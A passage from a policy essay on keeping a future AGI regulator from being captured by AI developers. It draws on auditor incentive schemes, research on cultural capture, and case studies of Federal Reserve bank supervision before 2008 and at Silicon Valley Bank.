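Competing auditors also need a reason to invest in better tests. Bova, Di Stefano and Han modelled this in *Both Eyes Open* (2023), a paper on what they call "vigilant incentives". Paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe practice they catch can fail to provide that reason, because developers can learn which auditors are careful and behave well only when one is auditing them. The careful auditor then spends money on testing, finds nothing and earns no bounty, which leaves it worse off than a careless auditor that also finds nothing but saves the cost of the tests.

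Bova and his co-authors propose instead that the government pay every auditor except those that miss something they should have caught. If the payment is $1 million and careful testing costs $300,000, a careful auditor keeps $700,000. A careless auditor of a reckless developer earns more than that only if the government has less than a 30% chance of discovering the miss.

Under a similar rule in the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to revoke an auditor's licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless the auditor had reported the flaw and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Like the payment scheme, this rule works only if someone discovers the flaws that auditors miss. An authority with no testers of its own would have to ask another auditor to look for them or wait for an accident to reveal them.

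A single private body for the whole industry would stop developers from shopping among auditors. Sacks says that Amodei favours one modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. In Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), Sacks calls such a body "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicts that it will become "pure regulatory capture". He is right that the developers would have only one body to win over. But with only five developers to audit, a few auditors assigned by the authority would probably be safer than a monopoly or an open market.

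### What to settle before relying on an auditor

The designer of an audit system should first decide what the auditor will judge. In Illinois, the auditor will mainly check whether a developer has met the law's disclosure duties and followed its own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year. The FRONTIER Act would give its licensed auditors the much broader task of deciding whether a developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its risk of catastrophe. That judgment is partly political, so the authority should make it itself, using the auditor's facts.

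Without an auditor's full report and supporting materials, an authority could hardly tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. Illinois lets developers redact trade secrets and security details, and its agency is entitled only to the redacted version. Developers there may also restrict an auditor's note-taking. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary demand a licensed auditor's full report and supporting materials.

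Rules should also limit when auditors can take jobs with the companies they audit. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred an auditor from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the final law bars job-seeking only during the audit. A ban that ends with the audit does almost nothing to discourage an auditor from being lenient in the hope of a job afterwards.

The designer must also decide what penalties a bad auditor would face. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed auditors from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Without some protection, most firms might turn down the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But this protection would leave loss of the licence as the main penalty, and a political appointee would control licensing. A president who wanted a model released could use that control against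 an auditor who objected.

Finally, someone has to act on an auditor's warning. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model but would not have to. An honest auditor would be of little use if the developer could persuade the Secretary to do nothing. An independent authority could act without the Secretary's approval, but if the developers captured it, they could influence both the auditor's licence and the response to its warnings.

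## Keeping regulators from absorbing the industry's outlook

An official can come to see AI much as a developer's managers do, even if the official owns no shares in the company, wants no job there and has full access to its files. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, attributes this cultural capture to ordinary habits of mind. Regulators are more likely to adopt a position if they hear it from people they identify with, people of higher status or people they know.

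### Identity, status and relationships

People easily identify with a group. When psychologists sorted volunteers into groups at random or by some trivial trait, the volunteers gave more money to members of their own group. A regulator might identify with the industry or with the people it is supposed to protect. Bank regulators typically station staff inside large institutions. Kwak describes a visit to one large financial institution in 2010 by staff of the new American agency for consumer finance. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person, who worked for another of the institution's regulators, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

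Status can influence people even when it has no bearing on the question. In one experiment, researchers awarded stars to some participants, supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but in fact more or less at random. Participants with stars then received better offers when bargaining over money. Kwak thinks banks benefited from their wealth and glamour, and from the Nobel prizes of economists who favoured financial innovation, whose endorsement was visible even to regulators who could not follow the mathematics.

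People find it harder to do something that would hurt someone they have a personal relationship with. In Lake Charles, Louisiana, many of the government's offshore-oil inspectors had worked on the platforms they inspected and had grown up in the same towns as the crews. According to Kwak, the pressure not to hurt someone increases with how often the two people meet and how easily each can see what the other does.

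### Telling it apart from a bribe or a good argument

Kwak argues that cultural capture is harder to undo than bribery or persuasion by evidence, because the official sincerely believes the company's argument and does not realise how much her belief owes to the person who made it. A bribed official, by contrast, knows why she sided with the company and would switch for a better offer, and one who was persuaded by the evidence should change her mind if the evidence changes.

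In principle, the test for cultural capture is whether the regulator would have accepted the same argument from a stranger, but nobody can rerun the decision to find out. Kwak thinks it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture determined a policy. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), he says the hard part of developing the theory was separating cultural capture from ideology. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he concedes that regulatory decisions always have several sufficient causes.

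Trusting a familiar source can also be reasonable. A tester who used to work at OpenAI may believe a former colleague because he has usually been right. Her trust becomes a problem when it is greater than his record justifies, or when she takes an equally reliable outsider less seriously.

A decision that suits the industry also reveals little about how officials reached it. Moss and Carpenter describe the American radio commission's refusal in 1927 to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which scholars often attributed to the quiet influence of existing broadcasters. A closer study found essentially no evidence of that influence, and listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

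Even proven cultural capture might not meet Carpenter and Moss's strict definition, which requires the industry to have acted deliberately. The definition would cover a developer that sets out to make officials feel like insiders, but not two people who became friends at university before either worked in AI.

An AGI authority could, however, run a version of the test on its own staff. It could give half its reviewers a safety argument under a developer's name and the other half the same argument under a university's. If more reviewers approved the argument under the developer's name, the authority would have direct evidence of bias. It would need to repeat the test with many arguments, because with 20 reviewers in each half, a result of 12 approvals to 8 could easily be chance.

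### Measuring identification with an industry

Some of the most direct evidence comes from the Netherlands, where about half of financial supervisors have worked in the industry. In *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, Veltrop and de Haan (2014) surveyed staff at the country's two financial supervisory agencies. The survey measured identification with the industry through questions such as whether criticism of the financial sector felt like a personal insult and whether respondents usually called the sector "we".

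Supervisors who had spent longer in the industry identified with it more, but the correlation was only 0.17, so time in the industry accounted for about 3% of the variation in identification. Those who identified more with the industry also rated their own performance lower. This was not true of supervisors who identified strongly with their profession as supervisors.

The survey does not directly show that these people were lenient. Because it was anonymous, Veltrop and de Haan could not get ratings from managers, so they asked respondents how their boss would rate them. The questions covered things like completing assigned duties, which a lenient supervisor might do very well.

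A study by Veltrop et al. combined an experiment with a survey at two Dutch supervisory agencies, and found that supervisors who identified with the financial sector were more lenient. Industry experience contributed to leniency by increasing this identification, though less so among people with a strong professional identity.

Veltrop and de Haan also cite Cohen's 1986 study of the American communications regulator. The study found that between 1955 and 1974, commissioners who had worked in the industry supported its interests more than other commissioners did, throughout their time in office. An AGI authority's recruits from OpenAI or Google would resemble these commissioners more than they would the SEC's recruits from private law firms, who were no more lenient than their colleagues.

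### How well the theory fits AI

Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most when regulators resemble the people they regulate and share friends with them, when the industry has high status and an attractive social purpose, and when the issues are technically complex. Veltrop and de Haan say finance meets all these conditions. Frontier AI probably does too. Former developer staff already hold senior posts at the public testing bodies. Developers say they want to make AI safe, which is also why many officials took their jobs. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named status as one of the channels of influence.

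Evaluators embedded in a developer would be especially exposed, because they would see its staff every day. They might also share funders with others in the field. The AI Safety Fund, which pays for independent research on testing, gets part of its money from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. Limits on shareholdings and future jobs would not remove these influences. Kwak suggests that an industry has more reason to rely on cultural capture when the law blocks bribes and similar rewards.

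Documented cases in which a shared outlook changed an AI policy are much harder to find than reasons to expect them. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* cites the research agreements that the US AI Safety Institute announced with developers in August 2024. AI Now, which campaigns for tougher rules on technology companies, sees the agreements as proof that the government had let the industry's experts lead. But the Safety Institute could not compel testing, so even an official hostile to the industry might have signed them.

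### How safety research can support voluntary rules

A shared outlook could affect which kinds of rules officials consider. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can use their safety research to steer governments toward voluntary standards. A developer promises to add safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of ability, and presents the tests as rigorous enough to rely on. When legislators propose binding rules, the developer replies that the science of testing is too young for detailed law. Governments and universities then work to improve the tests. Their involvement makes the tests look more authoritative, which makes the voluntary promises look more adequate.

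Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2024 that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". He was giving the company's response to SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have regulated the largest AI models. In 2023, OpenAI had also called the science of AI risk "nascent" and urged governments to help develop it.

The developers' two claims are compatible, since a test can be good enough to prompt extra precautions without being good enough to write into a statute. But immature tests are also a reason for stricter rules. If nobody can reliably tell whether a model is dangerous, a regulator has more reason to delay its release. An official who has discussed the problem only with developers might never consider this.

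Yew and Judge point to a case where a legislature's staff seem to have adopted a developer's description of its own technique. Documents from the European Parliament say that Constitutional AI "ensures" that a model follows its rules. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of using one AI system to supervise another according to written principles, is meant to make good behaviour more likely but cannot guarantee it. The wording may reflect trust in Anthropic or just careless drafting.

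Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety techniques fail. Their evidence mostly shows what companies said and stood to gain, and does not establish that officials changed their minds as a result. Events since 2025 also complicate their account. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were at odds with President Trump, who had resisted calls for more government oversight. But a developer can want more oversight and still prefer a kind that lets it choose its own auditor.

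### When the developers' employees want stricter rules

People who have worked for a developer do not necessarily share its managers' views on regulation. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 on pacing AI development. In September, some went further and backed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had set safety rules. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, publicly supported the bill.

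These employees chose to speak out, so they may not be typical of their colleagues. But people who leave a developer to join a regulator are not typical either, and many may leave because they are worried.

An authority that recruited mainly from safety teams might be strict but narrow, spending most of its time on the danger of losing control of AI and little on discrimination or working conditions. Yew and Judge similarly warn that research on automated safety methods can draw regulators' attention away from the human labour that AI depends on.

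Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff tend to join because they want to protect the environment. Some critics say that environmental groups have captured the agency, and an AGI authority could likewise be accused of capture by AI safety groups. Capture by safety groups would not in itself be industry capture, but the resulting rules might still suit a large developer if its smaller rivals could not afford to follow them.

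### Countermeasures and the evidence for them

Hiring people from varied professional backgrounds can help prevent a single outlook from dominating. *Social Capture of US and EU Competition Policy*, which applies the same three routes to competition regulators, recommends more diversity and less use of the revolving door, but warns of difficult trade-offs. Rejecting everyone who has worked for a developer would deprive an AGI authority of much of its expertise. If the Dutch figures carry over to AI, it would also be a poor way to screen out people who identify with the industry, since time spent working there predicts little about who does.

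There is better evidence for a strong professional identity, which both Dutch studies found weakened the effects of identifying with the industry. Veltrop and de Haan also cite a 1979 study by Berry, which found less capture at regulatory commissions with bigger budgets and stricter recruitment. Moss and Carpenter report that three American public health agencies had built up their own scientific expertise and were more independent of industry than the agency that regulates gun dealers. An AGI authority might build up such expertise through its own training and long careers. However, the Dutch studies measured a professional identity that supervisors already had, and did not test whether an employer can create one.

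Rotating testers among developers should weaken their personal ties to each developer's staff. Kwak's sources support rotation only indirectly. In one study, supermarket cashiers worked faster when productive colleagues stood behind them, but not if their shifts rarely overlapped. A tester who expects to leave a developer in six months may likewise care less about what its staff think of her. But rotation would do little to stop her from identifying with the AI field as a whole, and with each move she would lose some detailed knowledge of a developer's systems.

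A publicly funded advocate could argue for people who have no lobbyists. Moss and Carpenter describe research suggesting that consumer representatives in insurance regulation need expertise, legitimacy and a shared purpose. A shared purpose may be hard to find in AI, where the same advocate might have to represent artists, parents and people worried about human extinction.

The advocate would also need a lot of staff. Gary Gensler, head of the American derivatives regulator, estimated in early 2011 that over 90% of its 475 meetings in the previous five months had been with large institutions or corporations. To raise everyone else's share from a tenth to a third without cutting the industry's meetings, advocates would have had to attend about 165 more, or roughly three every two working days. Limiting the developers' meetings would take far fewer staff.

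Assigned dissent means giving someone the job of arguing against the decision the authority is leaning towards. Kwak supports this with an experiment using mock lawsuits, in which making each side list the weaknesses of its own case eliminated its bias in its own favour. An AGI authority's reviewers could do the same before approving a model. They would also need a duty to answer objections. The economist Raghuram Rajan told a Federal Reserve conference in 2005 that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable, but the Fed did not change its policy.

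Recording officials' contacts with developers would at least let outsiders count them, as Gensler did. Publishing the record might also change behaviour, since people conform more to the expectations of those watching them, and the public would then be watching too. Kwak offers no test of this at a regulator. A register would miss dinners between old friends, and strict rules could lead to more conversations in such settings.

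Outside reviewers can help because they have different colleagues and friends. Moss and Carpenter report the argument that the White House office that reviews American regulations is hard to capture because it deals with many industries. Insulating an AGI authority from elected officials could remove this check. Veltrop and de Haan warn that freeing supervisors from political control increases the risk of industry capture, though their survey did not test this. An insulated authority would therefore have a greater need for a public advocate and for dissenters on its own staff, and it would have to protect those dissenters from their colleagues as well as from the developers.

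## Bank supervision at the Federal Reserve before 2008 and at Silicon Valley Bank

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the U.S. central bank, is better protected from elected officials than almost any other American regulator. Its seven governors serve 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause. The Fed also funds itself, mainly from interest on bonds, so Congress cannot cut its budget. Yet it failed to restrain the banks it supervised before the 2008 financial crisis, and it failed again with Silicon Valley Bank. That bank's collapse in March 2023 cost the federal deposit insurance fund about $16.1 billion, according to PYMNTS's *SVB's Collapse Cost $16 Billion, and Fed's Watchdog Wants to Know Why*.

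Insulation was evidently not enough to make the Fed a tough supervisor. It is harder to say whether the banks had captured it, because supervisors can hold back for many reasons. They may share the banks' outlook, be slowed by their own procedures, have too few staff, make honest mistakes, or follow a policy that Congress and political appointees have chosen.

### How the Fed supervises banks, and who governs it

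The Fed's Board of Governors in Washington writes rules and delegates most supervision to 12 regional Reserve Banks. Their examiners meet a large bank's managers regularly, read its internal reports and rate it on factors such as management and liquidity (its ability to find cash when customers want their money back). When they see a problem, they send the bank a formal finding called a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. A bank that does not improve may have to sign a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement to fix particular problems. The next steps are formal orders and fines. The ratings and most findings are confidential, so outsiders usually cannot tell that a bank is in trouble with its supervisor.

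Bankers help govern the Reserve Banks. Each Reserve Bank has nine directors. The commercial banks in its region elect six, three of whom represent the banks, and the Board of Governors appoints the other three. Directors are not supposed to take part in supervising individual banks, but until 2010 all nine helped choose the Reserve Bank's president, who oversees the examiners. The Dodd-Frank Act took that vote away from the three bank representatives.

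It still looks bad when a Reserve Bank's board includes people from the banks it supervises. Stephen Friedman chaired the New York Fed's board in late 2008 while he was also a director and shareholder of Goldman Sachs, which had just come under the Fed's supervision. Greg Becker, Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, joined the board of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised his bank, in 2019 and left on the day the bank failed. No public evidence shows that Becker used the seat to get lenient treatment, but an examiner might well have hesitated to criticise a man who helped govern her employer.

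### The years before 2008

Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to find out what caused the crisis. In its 2011 report, the majority concluded that the crisis was avoidable and that regulators had powers they chose not to use. Its main example was the Fed's regulation of mortgages. A 1994 law let the Fed ban unfair lending by any mortgage lender, including those it did not supervise. In 2001, the Fed extended its rules on expensive mortgages, and its economists expected them to cover as much as 38% of subprime loans, which go to borrowers with poor credit. Lenders changed their terms to avoid the rules, which covered only about 1% of those loans. The Fed did not adopt broad lending rules until July 2008, too late to prevent the damage.

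The commission also reported that the financial industry spent $2.7 billion on federal lobbying between 1999 and 2008. This money mostly went toward influencing elected politicians, and it does not explain why the Fed's governors, who were not elected, did not use their own powers. Four of the ten commissioners, all Republican appointees, rejected the majority's account of the crisis.

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed until 2006, offered one explanation when he told Congress in October 2008 that he was in "shocked disbelief" because banks' self-interest had not led them to protect their shareholders. He had believed in free markets since long before he joined the Fed, so the banks did not need to persuade him. If they contributed, it would have been by supporting the appointment of people who already agreed with them.

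Thin staffing explains only part of the weakness in supervision. According to the commission, the Board found in a 2005 review that the New York Fed's team at Citigroup had not grown in line with the bank's problems. In a second review in 2009, after Citigroup had needed a rescue, the Board judged the team well staffed but still found serious weaknesses in its supervision of the bank.

### The Beim report

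William Dudley, who became president of the New York Fed in 2009, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim worked with a small group of the bank's staff and interviewed officials about the lessons of the crisis. The *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) was internal and became public only because the crisis commission later released it.

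Officials told Beim about two kinds of deference, one of which was to the banks. Supervisors had assumed that large banks could manage their own risks and that markets would correct mistakes, so they were reluctant to impose their own views. Some interviewees described the "capture" of examiners stationed at a bank, and one reported seeing it set in within three weeks of starting the job.

Fed staff also deferred to their own bosses. Interviewees described strong pressure for consensus and a habit of finding out what a manager thought before offering an opinion. Several layers of officials reviewed each finding and tended to soften it. Since everyone had agreed to each decision, nobody felt personally responsible for it.

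Beim recommended that the New York Fed hire experts willing to challenge banks, even if some turned out to be disruptive colleagues, and that managers encourage them to speak up.

The report is good evidence of what officials believed had gone wrong, since they were criticising their own employer in private. But they were looking back after a disaster, and Beim had no comparison with a Reserve Bank that had done better. Examiners who defer to banks because they trust them too much fit Kwak's theory of cultural capture, while examiners who defer to their managers out of fear could be found in almost any bureaucracy. Fear of managers can still help the industry, because a bank then has to persuade only a few senior people.

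### Carmen Segarra's recordings

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with experience at several banks, was the kind of expert Beim had in mind. The New York Fed hired her in October 2011 and assigned her to Goldman Sachs, where she examined how the firm handled conflicts of interest. She concluded that it had no firm-wide policy that met the Fed's guidance. She says her superiors pressed her to change this conclusion and dismissed her in May 2012 because she refused.

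Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life broadcast parts of them in September 2014. In one recording, supervisors discuss a deal in which Goldman was to hold shares for the Spanish bank Santander, which would help Santander appear to have more capital. A senior supervisor thought the deal was legal but shady. The Fed team raised its concerns gently in a meeting with Goldman, and afterwards one member of the team worried that tougher questions would discourage Goldman from telling the Fed about such deals.

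The worry that a firm will share less with a strict supervisor would be much stronger at an AGI authority that had no legal right to a developer's information. An official there could go easy on OpenAI just to keep the information coming, without liking the company or wanting a job there. The Fed's examiners had less excuse for leniency, because banks must give them the records they request.

The New York Fed categorically rejected the allegations about its supervision and said it had dismissed Segarra for her performance. The recordings show deferential conversations, but they cannot settle the dispute because Segarra chose when to record, journalists chose what to broadcast, and supervisors may have been firmer in unrecorded meetings.

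Segarra sued in 2013 under a law that protects bank regulators' employees who report a possible violation of a law or regulation. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2014 because the Fed's guidance on conflicts of interest was only advice, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2015. Neither court decided whether her finding was right or why she lost her job.

The Fed's long terms and protection from removal did not help the examiner, because they apply to governors, and an examiner depends on her managers. Whistleblower protection for an AGI authority's testers should cover reports that a developer has ignored official guidance, because much of the authority's early work would probably take the form of guidance.

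### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors and put much of the money into long-term bonds. The bonds lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. According to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, 94% of the deposits were uninsured. Customers therefore had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

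Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published a review seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank's collapse. The review's *Executive Summary* blames the bank's managers first, but it also says that supervisors saw many of the problems and were slow to act on them.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | After a new law, the Fed raises the threshold for its large-bank supervision from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion |
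| February 2021 | Silicon Valley Bank crosses the new threshold, and the San Francisco Fed starts to form a larger team |
| November 2021 | Supervisors issue six findings on liquidity and consider a downgrade, but decide to wait |
| May 2022 | They issue three urgent findings, on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | They downgrade the bank for the first time since at least 2017 |
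| November 2022 | They issue their first formal finding on interest-rate risk |
| December 2022 | An internal Fed memo reports that clients have withdrawn a net $49 billion that year |
| 8–10 March 2023 | The bank announces a $1.8 billion loss, customers withdraw over $40 billion in a day, and state regulators close it |

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Fifteen of them had been open for at least 16 months. Supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, which was still a draft.

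The Federal Reserve's review lists all 31 findings. About 13 concern computer systems, access controls or data security, six concern liquidity, and one concerns interest-rate risk. Examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank handled interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but until November 2022 they mentioned these weaknesses only as advice.

The current vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, went further in an October 2026 speech. She said that none of the 54 findings the Fed had issued since 2019 addressed the bank's core financial risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. This seems to conflict with the seven findings on liquidity and interest rates. She may mean that those seven criticised the bank's methods, such as the design of its stress tests, but did not require it to hold more cash or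 fewer long-term bonds. If so, she has a good point. An AGI authority could make the same mistake by sending a developer dozens of comments on its paperwork while letting it keep selling a dangerous model.

### Why the supervisors waited

There is little sign that the supervisors shared the bank's outlook. They issued 54 findings against it in about four years, which would be unlikely if they were favouring it. Barr's team found no evidence of unethical behaviour by supervisors, although an internal review might not have uncovered a private understanding. Supervisors did accept the bank's description of its repeated shortfalls in its own liquidity stress tests as "operational", although these broke a Fed regulation and should have led to an urgent finding.

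Honest error explains part of the supervisors' delay. A standard measure of stable deposits made the bank look safe because it counted large uninsured accounts as dependable. In early 2022 the bank expected higher interest rates to increase its income, and it did not tell supervisors otherwise until October. But by then supervisors had known for almost a year that the bank's liquidity planning was inadequate, so error does not explain why they waited to require the bank to improve it.

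Supervision staff across the Federal Reserve System also fell by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%. Scheduled supervision hours at Silicon Valley Bank fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. These declines may explain why examiners missed problems in those years. But the San Francisco Fed then expanded its team for the bank from about eight people to 15 by the end of 2022, and the larger team still moved slowly after finding the problems.

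Slow procedure is the most plausible explanation for these later delays. In autumn 2021, the new team considered rating the bank's governance as deficient but held off, partly because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. The San Francisco Fed had the formal power to change the rating, but in practice it sought agreement from Board staff in Washington. The memorandum of understanding needed comments from lawyers and officials at three organisations, and some of them wanted to see the results of further examinations first.

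Board staff were meant to both help with the San Francisco Fed's work and check it. They rated its supervision programmes "Strong" or "Effective" every year from 2019 to 2022, and in 2022 they praised the Silicon Valley Bank team's "superior ability". Staff who had agreed to a supervisor's decisions were poorly placed to criticise them, and San Francisco officials had a reason to defer to the people who would grade their work. An AGI authority should not let the team that reviews its decisions help make them.

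The Fed's inspector general reached a similar conclusion. *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that the supervisory approach had not evolved with the bank's risks. Banking Dive quotes its conclusion that the Fed "should have acted earlier or taken stronger action" on several occasions. The Government Accountability Office found in 2024 that the Fed's procedures were unclear about when supervisors should move to tougher measures. It suggested that Congress consider triggers for early action based on more than a bank's capital, because a bank can have plenty of capital on paper and still be close to failing.

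### Why waiting felt safer than acting

The economist Amit Seru, who co-wrote the study of bank regulators' careers, thinks the problem is that supervisors risk more by acting than by waiting. In *Artificial Intelligence and Improving Bank Supervision*, an Arabic-language newspaper article, he writes that an official who acts and turns out to be wrong faces criticism from politicians and bankers. If she waits, the bank's problems may go away, or surface so late that nobody can blame her.

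Suppose that acting against a healthy bank would do one unit of damage to an examiner's career, and being blamed for a bank's failure would do three. If there is only a one-in-five chance that anyone would trace a failure to her, waiting on a bank that then fails does her 0.6 units of damage on average. If q is the chance that the bank is in serious trouble, acting is better for her career only when 0.6q is greater than 1 − q, which means that q must be above 62.5%.

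The public would want her to act much sooner. If an unnecessary intervention costs $50 million and a necessary one prevents a $16.1 billion loss, intervening is worthwhile whenever the chance of serious trouble is above about 0.3%.

The industry can make an examiner even more cautious without offering her anything. If complaints from bankers doubled the career damage from acting wrongly, she would have to be 77% sure she was right before acting. In a letter the Senate Banking Committee published, Democratic senators asked Bowman about reports that she had pressured or removed examiners after bank executives complained about them. The reports are allegations, but even false reports of this kind could make other examiners more cautious.

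She would act more readily if she had to answer for waiting. If she were certain to be blamed for a failure, she would act at anything above 25%. Seru suggests using AI to flag a bank whose risks have clearly worsened and requiring supervisors to explain any decision to wait. He also wants the Fed to protect officials whose reasonable decisions turn out to be wrong.

### The dispute over deregulation

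The most contested question about Silicon Valley Bank is what part Congress and political appointees played. A 2018 law raised the general threshold for stricter rules from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, but let the Fed keep them for banks above $100 billion. In 2019 the Fed used this discretion to apply lighter rules, with long transition periods, to banks of roughly Silicon Valley Bank's size. The bank would not have faced its first official stress test until 2024.

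Barr's review estimates that, under the older rules for the largest banks, Silicon Valley Bank would have been about 9% short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17% short by February 2023, so the bank would have had to act earlier. The comparison is uncertain because the bank might have limited its growth to avoid those rules.

Supervisors also told Barr's team that after 2018 they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more proof before criticising them, although no written policy required this. In 2021, staff dropped a planned memorandum of understanding about the bank's computer systems because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

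Bowman hired an outside firm, Starling, to look again, and published its first findings in September 2026. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports that supervisors knew or should have known about the main weaknesses by March 2022. Starling attributes their delay partly to a longstanding "culture of risk aversion" and confusion about who could make decisions. Starling says neither the 2018 changes nor any directive from Randal Quarles was a cause. Quarles led the deregulation as vice chair for supervision and left that post in October 2021.

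Neither review had a neutral sponsor. Barr, a Democratic appointee, was judging a Republican predecessor's policy, and Bowman had voted for that policy as a governor. In a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators said that Starling appeared closely connected to Quarles. According to *Warren Presses Fed For Details Of Early SVB Report Access* (Hill, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, has since asked why some outside experts saw Starling's report early. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* defends the new work by saying that Fed staff had prepared the first review quickly and with a limited scope.

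The two accounts are partly compatible. Beim heard about fear of speaking up and endless consensus-seeking at the New York Fed in 2009, so Starling is probably right that the caution was much older than the 2018 law. But Barr's interviewees said it had grown worse. Quarles's influence may also have outlasted his departure in 2021, because supervisors may have continued to expect resistance after he left. Starling's finding concerns the delay in supervision. Even if the new rules did not cause that delay, they could still have left the bank with too little cash.

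Others doubt that the rules mattered much. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, accepts that supervision failed but puts more weight on inflation and the Fed's interest rate increases. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) argues that the examiners already had considerable powers but were using them on the wrong things, acting more like management consultants than guardians of a bank's finances. The list of findings on computer systems supports this view.

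The best evidence of industry capture, as Carpenter and Moss define it, concerns Congress. In 2015 Becker urged the Senate Banking Committee to raise the $50 billion threshold, arguing that banks like his did not threaten the financial system. Other banks lobbied for the same change, and Congress made it with votes from both parties. The lobbying meets the definition's requirement that the industry acted deliberately. It is less clear whether the law also went against the public interest, since it relieved many banks that did not fail.

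An independent regulator cannot stop Congress from changing the law, but the Fed had the discretion to keep stricter rules for banks with more than $100 billion in assets, and its governors, who have 14-year terms, decided not to. Presidents choose those governors and, every four years, a vice chair for supervision, so a president can change a regulator's direction without dismissing anyone or changing its budget. The Fed's examiners then adjusted to what they thought the new leaders wanted.

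### What the Fed has changed since

Some of the recent changes should make it harder to leave a problem unaddressed. Examiners now send monthly reports of unresolved concerns directly to senior officials. Seru describes plans to cut layers of committees and put five regional heads in charge of supervision. This could speed up decisions, but it would also give banks fewer people to win over.

Other changes might have helped Silicon Valley Bank avoid scrutiny if they had come earlier. In November 2025, the Fed revised its ratings for large banks so that a bank with one mildly deficient rating out of three can still count as "well managed". The Fed also stopped presuming that it would take enforcement action over such a rating. Silicon Valley Bank received exactly one such rating in August 2022, less than seven months before it failed, so it would have counted as well managed under the new system.

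In October 2025, Bowman also announced that the Fed Board's supervision division would shrink by about 30% by the end of 2026. She argues that supervisors should concentrate on the risks that could make a bank fail, and the long list of findings at Silicon Valley Bank partly supports her. But a smaller team has to correctly judge which risks those are, and Silicon Valley Bank's examiners did not consider interest rates a material risk until late 2022.

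### What carries over to AI

An AGI authority would face the same temptation to wait, and probably a stronger one. The evidence that a model is dangerous will often be uncertain, while the drawbacks of delaying it will be obvious at once, and the developer will complain loudly. The authority would also have less time. If it took seven months to draft an informal agreement, as the Fed did, the developer might have replaced the model before anybody signed.

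A 60-day deadline for fixing serious flaws would help. The authority could require that limits on a model take effect automatically if its developer misses the deadline, unless a named official signs a public statement explaining why they should not. A developer could still lobby the official for an exemption, but she would have to answer publicly for granting it.

Banking regulators can compare thousands of banks, but an AGI authority would have only a few developers to compare. The Fed's reviewers could see that Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings were unusual because similar banks had about a third as many. With five developers, the authority could not tell whether ten open findings meant a careless company or a strict examiner. If all five neglected the same danger, comparing them would make the neglect look normal, so the authority would have to set its standards in advance.

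Five developers are few enough for an AGI regulator to watch closely all the time. Silicon Valley Bank suffered from an abrupt change in its system of supervision when it grew past $100 billion in assets, and its new supervisors needed months to get to know it. The regulator could avoid this by assigning a full team to each developer from the start, but long contact with one company would lead the team to share its outlook and form personal ties with its staff.

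Bank supervisors also work under laws settled for decades. They have defined ratios, the power to see almost any record, and a recognised procedure for closing a failed bank. If even they hesitate, an AGI authority with vaguer standards would probably hesitate more. In 2018 the Fed clarified that its guidance does not have the force of law, and the courts had already relied on the same distinction in ruling against Segarra. The authority's most important safety requirements should therefore be binding rules, so that examiners who enforce them do not have to argue about whether developers must comply.

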